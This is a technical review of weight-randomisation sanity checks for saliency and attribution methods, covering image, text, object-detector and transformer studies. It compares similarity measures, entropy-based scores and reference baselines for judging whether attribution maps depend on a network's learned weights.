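A fully random network differs from a trained one in every layer, so these experiments can't show which layers made the maps different. This matters because the main criticism of Guided Backpropagation is that its maps don't depend on the later layers, which determine the class.

Suppose fine-tuning makes the early and middle layers respond strongly to espresso cups and hardly at all to baboons. A method that uses only those layers will highlight the espresso and leave the baboon dark. If someone replaced the last layer so that the network answered "banana", the method would still produce the same map. The method would therefore pass Yona and Greenfeld's test without using the part of the network that turns features into an answer.

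The single-object argument also can't explain why the Guided Backpropagation map stayed identical when only the last layer of VGG-16 was randomised, because a shared object would lead the maps to highlight the same region but not to give every pixel the same score.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found a similar problem on images with several objects. They were responding to Arras and colleagues, who had tested attribution methods on CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes with questions about the objects in them. The z⁺ version of LRP had highlighted the object each question was about particularly well. This seemed to contradict the finding that its maps do not depend on the later layers, and Arras and colleagues suggested that the fault might become serious only in very deep networks.

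Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to an accuracy of 93.47 per cent, close to the earlier study's 93.3 per cent. They took 1,000 maps explaining the correct answer, then changed either the answer to be explained or the question. When they chose a wrong answer from the same category, the map looked unchanged. When they asked a different question, the highlights moved to other objects, and about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the scale as when they changed the answer.

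The network combines the question with the image before its later layers work out the answer. The convolutional layers turn the scene into an 8 by 8 grid, and the network attaches the question to each of the 4,096 pairs of grid positions. Training aligns the representation of the question with that of the image, so the relevant positions stand out before the later layers process them. The map can therefore highlight the right object among several and still be useless for explaining why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere".

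This experiment tested the z⁺ rule, not Guided Backpropagation, but it shows that correct highlighting in a scene with several objects does not prove that a method uses the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld have shown only that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on what a network learned, and that similar maps on single-object images are weak evidence against this. Their critics have better evidence about the last layers.

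Whether that fault rules out a method depends on what the method is used for. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed rejecting a method when its invariance is "incompatible with the requirements of the task at hand". For example, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) found that the methods tested could reveal a model's reliance on a spurious background, but that modified-backpropagation methods did not help detect that someone had reset a model's higher layers. A map that changes when the weights are randomised may still not help its users. In the same paper's user study, participants failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

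### Text instead of images

Kokhlikyan and colleagues used text instead of photographs. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from the SST2 dataset as positive or negative, then randomised it from the top down, with ten trials per layer. They compared the maps by cosine similarity. For integrated gradients, the median similarity fell to about zero with or without the input multiplier, so both versions passed, whereas the multiplier had kept SSIM high on photographs.

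The way the scores for text are combined is part of the explanation. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients scores every number in the list, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores to get one per token. Each score is the number's difference from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient. If a token's differences are (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, −0.6) and the average gradients in the trained network are (2, 1, 1, −1), the token's score is 1.7. If the gradients in the random network are (1, 2, −1.5, 0.5), it is −1.0. The differences are the same for both networks, but positive and negative products partly cancel, and the total depends on the gradients. Embeddings also lack the strong spatial patterns that make a photograph recognisable through noise.

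Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. Some of the difference probably comes from the measures, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also computed rank correlations for both, and those for integrated gradients were close to zero in both cases.

The maps for text are also very small. The example sentence "it is such a fantastic movie" has seven tokens, counting the marker at the start. Two unrelated signed maps with seven scores each typically have a cosine similarity about 0.38 above or below zero by chance. A single score is therefore weak evidence, and the median over repeated trials is much better. The small size of the maps may also explain why the rank correlations varied more for text than for images.

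A cosine similarity near zero for text can't serve as a standard for image heat maps. Token scores can be positive or negative, but many heat maps contain only positive values, which keeps the cosine high. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.75. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on an image classifier with built-in explanations, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 for its own maps after full randomisation, but a rank correlation of −0.163. The method would fail the test if judged by cosine similarity but pass if judged by rank correlation. The paper attributes high cosine values to smooth maps and warns against reading them in isolation.

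### Object detectors

Photographs with several objects don't guarantee a low similarity score either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. They used 15 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and compared the maps for the trained and fully random detectors by eye. They scored the changes out of 7 using six criteria, such as whether the map's texture changed and whether the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector. A high score means the map changed in the expected ways.

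| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad to either method left its scores unchanged. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The sample is small and the scoring subjective, but two of their explanations are specific enough to be useful. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the extra rule in Guided Backpropagation never applies and the method works like the plain gradient. Its perfect score is therefore not evidence in favour of the usual version. On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced maps with similar checkerboard patterns, which kept SSIM relatively high even though the centre of the patterns had moved across the image.

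Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two ImageNet classifiers, and also found that none was consistently best. Their score is based on how much more complex a map becomes after randomisation, and they caution that the size of the objects in the images may affect the score. A ranking from ImageNet photographs may therefore not hold for images with much smaller objects.

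## Choosing measures and controls for a randomisation test

The tester has to make several decisions in a randomisation test, and most of them can turn a fail into a pass. The table lists sensible choices, the mistake each one prevents and a mistake it still allows.

| Choice | Prevents | Still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Report signed and unsigned scores | A false alarm from absolute values; a false pass from a sign flip | A low score from noise in both |
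| Use several measures | Mistaking a quirk of one formula for a property of the method | Errors that the measures share, such as similarity from the image's outlines |
| Divide each map by the root of its second moment | One extreme pixel setting the contrast of the whole map | An arbitrary range $L$ in the SSIM formula |
| Leave out pixels that score zero under any weights | A false alarm from shared blank areas | Similarity from the input multiplier in the other pixels |
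| Randomise every layer, or start from the input | A false alarm from trained activations in the lower layers | Missing a method that ignores only the later layers |
| Repeat with several sets of random weights | Taking one unusual draw for the normal result | A fault common to all the draws, such as weights that are too small |

### Combining the scores

The signed and unsigned rank correlations are more informative together. If the unsigned correlation is high and the signed one is near zero, the large values stayed in place but their signs changed at random, as happens when a method multiplies by the input. If the unsigned correlation is high and the signed one is close to −1, the whole map changed sign. If both are high, the pattern and its signs persisted, and the tester still has to find out whether the method or the lower layers preserved them. If both are near zero, the maps may be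 unrelated or just noisy.

A second measure helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. *qZACH-ViT* compares six methods on a small vision transformer for medical images, with 28 comparisons per method after full randomisation. Besides cosine similarity and rank correlation, it reports how many of the highest-scoring 10 per cent of image patches are the same in both maps. These are the averages for five of the methods:

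| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

(Attention rollout follows the transformer's attention weights from layer to layer. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the output.)

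The overlap is useful because, unlike the cosine, it has a known value for unrelated maps. Two independent rankings share about 10 per cent of their top tenth. RISE is at that level although its cosine is almost 1, so its important patches did change. Integrated gradients has the lowest cosine but the second-highest overlap, more than twice the chance level, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that it is the most clearly sensitive method on all its measures. With 196 patches and 28 comparisons, chance would move the average overlap by only about 0.01. The order of most patches therefore changed, but some of the brightest ones, which are what people look at, stayed where they were.

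Leaving out the pixels fixed at zero is simple for MNIST, where the black pixels are known in advance. It is harder when most scores are tiny but not exactly zero, because any cut-off is arbitrary. Lucatelli and colleagues avoided a cut-off in their weather network by using Pearson correlation, which gives little weight to tiny values but a great deal to very large ones. Suppose two maps of 50,000 pixels contain unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus one shared pixel with a value of 300. Their Pearson correlation is about 0.64, but without that pixel it would be about zero. A forecast for one place depends mostly on that place and its surroundings, so two maps could realistically share a peak there. Computing the correlation with and without the highest values would show how much it depends on such a peak.

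A randomisation test needs several sets of random weights, even if it uses many photographs. A thousand photographs explained with one random network still share a single draw of the output layer. When the activations feeding that layer come from a ReLU, they are never negative and partly resemble each other across photographs, so the random class score can easily have the same sign for most of them. One draw might therefore flip the sign of nearly all the maps, while another flips almost none.

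The tester should also list which parts of the model stay trained, because "full" randomisation often leaves some out and many papers don't disclose them. *Playing the Network Backward* discloses that its randomised vision transformer kept its trained position information, its normalisation layers and the weights that prepare each patch for the attention step. Some of the similarity between the paper's transformer maps may come from those parts.

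### Reference scores

A similarity of 0.3 means little until one knows what the same measure gives for maps that ought to be unrelated and for maps that ought to be identical. Five comparisons cover most of what can go wrong:

| Comparison | What the result reveals |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated random maps | How much similarity the measure and the scaling create by themselves |
| An edge detector's output before and after randomisation | Whether the code gives 1 when nothing depends on the weights |
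| A map and the input | How much of the image passes directly into the map |
| Maps from two different random networks | How much similarity arises without any training |
| Trained maps of two different photographs | How much similarity comes from habits such as highlighting the centre |

The random maps need to resemble real ones in contrast and smoothness. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) used strong noise, which gave no information about faint maps. Shuffling the pixels of each real map keeps its values, which solves the contrast problem, but it makes a smooth map rough. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so the map of another photograph is a better reference for them.

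The edge detector doesn't use the network's weights, so when it is tested as an attribution method, it must get a similarity of exactly 1. Any other score means that the code has a bug. The detector's output also shows the image's outlines, so if it correlates strongly with the random network's map, outlines are a likely reason for a high score. A strong correlation with only the trained network's map is weaker evidence, because a good map of a bird may legitimately follow the bird's edges.

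In October 2026, Lucatelli and colleagues used two of these references, the input and a second random network. They replaced all the weights of their weather network at once, with five random seeds, and compared four pairs: trained with random, random with random, trained with the input, and random with the input. In the Hurricane Laura forecasts they examined, the integrated-gradients maps of the trained and random networks were always less alike than the maps of two random networks. The pattern held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 of those with the largest errors. Gradient times input gave similar results.

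The comparison between two random networks is the most valuable of the four, because it measures the similarity that the input and the architecture produce with no training at all. A simple model shows how to use it. Suppose every map of a given input contains a common pattern, which any network would produce, plus a part specific to the network. If two random networks' maps have a correlation of $r_{RR}$, and a trained and a random network's maps have one of $r_{TR}$, the common pattern accounts for a share

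$$c_T=\frac{r_{TR}^2}{r_{RR}}$$

of the variance in the trained map. With $r_{RR}=0.5$ and $r_{TR}=0.3$, the share is 0.18. The other 82 per cent is specific to the trained network, though it may include noise. If both correlations were 0.5, half of the trained map would be common to all networks, exactly as in a random one. The same value of 0.5 for $r_{TR}$ is thus more or less worrying depending on $r_{RR}$, and few papers report $r_{RR}$.

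*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, which compares convolutional and transformer classifiers, uses the correlation between maps of different images as its reference. For maps that combine gradients and activations, randomising the classification head brought their correlation with the original maps close to zero, and below the reference for two of the classifiers. Requiring the correlation to fall below this reference is stricter than requiring it only to fall, because a pass cannot then be due to a tendency to highlight the same part of every picture.

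Using the map for another class as the reference keeps both the network and the image the same. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2025 comparison on satellite and aerial images, includes such a test, scored by SSIM. It also warns that the maps for two classes can be disproportionately similar when the labels depend on each other. If two kinds of land cover nearly always appear together, a network may use the same evidence for both, and a high similarity would then be correct.

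### The entropy-based test

Hedström and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. Their "efficient" version of the test measures how complex each map is and asks whether the complexity rises when every layer is random. For the trained network's map $e$ and the random network's map $\hat e$, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i$$

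To compute $\xi$, the tester sorts the attribution values into $B$ bins, finds the share $p_i$ in each bin, and takes the entropy of the histogram, $-\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$. The entropy is zero when all the values fall into one bin and largest when they spread evenly across the bins. The group used 100 bins, so the maximum is $\log 100\approx 4.6$. A high $\xi$ counts as good, unlike a high similarity score.

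Take a map with eight pixels and only four bins:

| Network | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |

The trained network's map has six low values and two high ones, as it might if it highlighted a small object. The random network's values are spread out. The score is $(1.39-0.74)/0.74\approx 0.88$, so the random network's map is 88 per cent more complex.

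The design needs only two maps per image and no order of layers. It also prevents noise from scoring well. A method that returns uniform random numbers gets the best possible result in the original test, but here both of its maps have an entropy of about 4.6, so its score is about zero.

Hedström and colleagues ran the test on ten attribution methods with four pairs of networks and datasets, and no method was best throughout. Even with every layer random, none of the maps reached the entropy of pure noise. The rankings differed considerably from those of the original test, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, both preferred in the 2018 work. Random maps, included as a control, consistently ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by a small margin.

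The group also checked whether the new test was more reliable, using their own earlier framework. It makes slight changes to the input or the network, which should leave the scores and rankings alone, and then severe ones, which should change them. The combined result runs from 0 to 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the entropy-based test scored higher than the original in 12 and lower in 4. The largest gain was from 0.600 to 0.740 on MNIST, but many differences were within the variation between runs. This kind of reliability is useful, but it doesn't show that a test measures the right thing.

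### Does a random network give a more complex map?

The entropy-based test assumes that randomising a network's weights makes the histogram of its attribution values more spread out. Its proponents argue that a random network is less certain about the class, so its explanation should contain less information. They measured the entropy of the networks' class probabilities and found that it rose under full randomisation. This supports the claim that random networks are less certain, but the step from uncertain predictions to spread-out attribution values is much weaker.

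The shape of the histogram can depend on how the random weights are drawn. In a linear model, the gradient map is the list of weights. With 50,000 weights and 100 bins between the smallest and the largest value, the entropy is about 3.9 if the weights are normally distributed and about 4.6 if they are uniformly distributed. If the trained map had an entropy of 2, the method would score 0.94 with normal random weights and 1.30 with uniform ones, although the choice of distribution has nothing to do with the method. If the trained weights happened to be uniformly distributed, replacing them with normal ones would give a score of −0.16, even though the two maps were unrelated.

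Some random networks also produce simpler maps. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model. They randomised the whole model with five seeds for each of three forecasts. Integrated gradients, RISE and ViT-CX (a method designed for vision transformers) gave nearly constant maps in all 15 runs, and the gradient maps were nearly constant in 10. In *Playing the Network Backward*, two methods that hide parts of the image gave exactly constant maps for a random ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on those parts. An exactly constant map puts every pixel into one bin, so its entropy is zero and its score is −1, the worst possible. A nearly constant map could get almost any score, because the bins would be scaled to the tiny variation that remained.

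Grad-CAM can have the same problem, since its final ReLU leaves a blank map when all the weighted sums are negative. This may be why it sometimes ranked below random maps. Whatever the reason, those rankings count against the premise. Random maps score about zero, so a method that ranks lower must have produced maps that became no more complex, or even simpler, after randomisation. A low score proves a fault in the method only if a faithful map of a random network would have been more complex, so Hedström and colleagues would be assuming their premise if they replied that the method had simply failed the test.

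The histogram has two further limitations. It doesn't record where the pixels are, so if randomisation moved all the high values from the bird to the sky unchanged, the score would be zero. Also, the entropy of an already complex map can rise only a little. The trained map in the eight-pixel example could score at most 0.88, but a map with 3, 2, 2 and 1 pixels in the four bins starts at an entropy of 1.32 and could score at most 0.05. This gives methods with sparse maps an advantage over methods with noisy ones, the opposite of the original test's bias. Guided Backpropagation's maps tend to be sparse and clean, so this might account for some of its rise in the rankings.

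Extreme pixels also affect the score. The group counts it as an advantage that the histogram needs no separate scaling, but its bins run from the map's smallest value to its largest, so a single extreme pixel can change them all. Adding one pixel with a value of 100 to a normally distributed map with a standard deviation of 1 cuts the map's entropy from 3.9 to about 1.4. If only the trained model's map has such a pixel, the score is about 1.8 regardless of what else changed.

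The test is still a useful addition because its faults differ from those of SSIM and rank correlation. A method that looks insensitive on all three is suspect. The test is hard to recommend as a replacement, and the 2025 satellite-image comparison makes better use of it by running it alongside the test with a second class.

### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), one of the more careful recent papers, drops SSIM because input structure and activation scale can keep similarity high, a reason taken from Binder and colleagues. It uses unsigned rank correlation and HOG similarity instead, but the same objection mostly applies to them. Taking absolute values makes rank correlation more vulnerable to structure from the input, and HOG similarity was designed to detect outlines. Both measures do avoid SSIM's constants and its sensitivity to scaling, which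 are good reasons to drop SSIM.

The paper's results for LIME and KernelSHAP show the problem. These methods divide the photograph into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, then hide some of them and measure how the output changes. After full randomisation of VGG-16, LIME had a HOG similarity of 0.864 and KernelSHAP one of 0.868, by far the highest values for that network, but their rank correlations were only 0.257 and 0.075. The researchers correctly explain that the superpixels come from the image, so their borders stay the same whatever scores they receive. HOG similarity alone would have wrongly suggested that both methods are insensitive to the network's weights.

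Negative values also need care, because partly opposite maps are still related. Grad-CAM++ had a rank correlation of −0.502 on ResNet-50, the lowest in the table, but the paper sensibly marks the value closest to zero as the best result. It also marks constant maps, to which it assigns a similarity of 0 by convention, so that readers don't mistake them for ordinary passes.

Reporting is more uneven in applied work. *Signal or noise?*, which tests attribution methods on electrocardiograms, plots the correlation between maps next to the network's performance as its weights are increasingly randomised. Both correlation and performance fell within the first three steps. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero, but for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation it declined more slowly and did not fall quite as far. Rank correlation gave similar results. Plotting performance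 is an easy control that shows when the network stopped working, but it can't show why three methods kept some similarity. That would require the maps of two random networks.

Some studies measure the size of the values instead of the similarity of the maps. *LAYER*, a study of tissue layers in low back pain, takes a significant drop in average saliency after randomisation as confirmation that its scores rely on the learned weights. But a method that multiplies an edge map by the class score would also pass this test. If randomisation lowers the score from 15 to 0.5, the average value falls by 97 per cent, although the pattern stays the same. Koprolin and colleagues also report size, as the ratio of the maps' energy after and before randomisation, which was about 0.00006 for integrated gradients. They had a better reason, because a correlation is meaningless for an almost flat map. Still,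 if energy means a sum of squares, dividing every value by 100 would give a ratio of 0.0001 with the pattern intact. A picture of the map, rescaled to its own range, would show whether the pattern had survived.

The conclusions drawn from a pass vary even more. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* calls the test "the minimum requirement" for an attribution method to be measuring the model at all. It reports three other measures for all 47 test patients and says none of this is evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomised three networks from the top layer down and compared their Grad-CAM maps by SSIM. Because the score fell, it concludes that the heatmaps give reliable insights into the features behind a pneumonia diagnosis. The fall supports only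 the weaker claim that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

### SSIM thresholds

Researchers who use SSIM have to decide how low the score must be for a method to pass, and there is no good general answer. The pneumonia study's criterion is "a clear reduction". The threshold of 0.99 that the 2023 study borrowed from work on image quality would let nearly any method pass. A stricter limit such as 0.5 would be just as arbitrary, although it sounds more reasonable.

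*Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* compares the Grad-CAM map for one scan with a tumour to the map from the randomised network, and reports an SSIM of 0.024, a Pearson correlation of 0.042 and a rank correlation of 0.056. The original map was concentrated on the tumour, while the map from the randomised network looked like unstructured noise. The paper counts this as a pass, and three measures that agree are much better evidence than SSIM alone.

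Suppose instead that the new map had been a compact spot in another part of the brain. If each map had a spot covering 10 per cent of the patches and was otherwise blank, 80 per cent of the patches would be blank in both maps and would score 1. The patches under either spot would score about 0, so the SSIM would be about 0.8. With a limit of 0.5, the method would fail the test in this case but pass when the random map is noisy, even though the important region would have moved completely in both cases. The rank correlation for the two spots would be slightly below zero, correctly showing that the maps do not match.

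A threshold therefore makes sense only relative to a reference score for the same method, network and images. The tester could estimate this reference by shifting or swapping the real maps and measuring the SSIM between unrelated ones, then check whether the score after randomisation is clearly higher. The tumour study's result also comes from a single scan, and a distribution over many scans and seeds would be more convincing than one scan's score reported to three decimals.

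### Yes-or-no check or ranking

Researchers still disagree about how to use the result of a randomisation test. Binder and colleagues accept a yes-or-no check but reject rankings. Hedström and colleagues publish rankings, but also say that no single measure is enough to judge an explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses the size of the similarity to compare versions of its own method. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compares networks, and concludes that pretraining makes explanations depend more on the learned weights but doesn't consistently improve the maps' agreement with expert-drawn regions. The lack of consistent improvement in agreement is a reason not to treat the greater dependence on weights as a gain in quality.

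The argument for ranking methods is that a yes-or-no answer discards too much information. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested passed such a check, so it can't help anyone choose between them, and the difference between a similarity of 0.95 and one of 0.05 surely matters in some way.

A difference in similarity scores between attribution methods may come from the noise, the smoothness or the input multiplier, and the order of the methods depends on the measure. In the *qZACH-ViT* results, integrated gradients ranks first by cosine similarity and near the bottom by overlap. *Playing the Network Backward* recorded the similarity for each of its 565 photographs after partial randomisation. The photographs whose gradient maps changed most were hardly ever the ones whose LRP maps changed most, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.30. Ranking methods by score is defensible when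 they differ in only one respect, as when Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran integrated gradients with and without its multiplier, but not when they differ as much as Grad-CAM and the gradient.

Much of the disagreement about the yes-or-no check comes from leaving the question vague. Asking whether the map changed at all is too easy, because any method that uses the weights anywhere will pass. A better question is whether the trained network's map differs from a random network's map by more than two random networks' maps differ from each other. Lucatelli and colleagues were able to answer yes, using a statistical test over 50 forecasts at a time. Even a sound method can fail this check if the image contains only one object worth highlighting, so the images need to include cases where training should make a difference.

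The other way to make the check harder is to randomise particular layers separately. In the cattle study, LeGrad, a method for vision transformers, looked acceptable because the full sequence of randomisation changed its maps. Randomising only the last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The unchanged activations in the lower blocks could explain some of that similarity. Even so, a map that hardly changes when the diagnosis does is a poor explanation of the diagnosis, and the researchers declined to rely on LeGrad. They describe passing a sanity check as "a weak guarantee". A specific failure like LeGrad's is more informative because it shows which part of the network the maps leave out.
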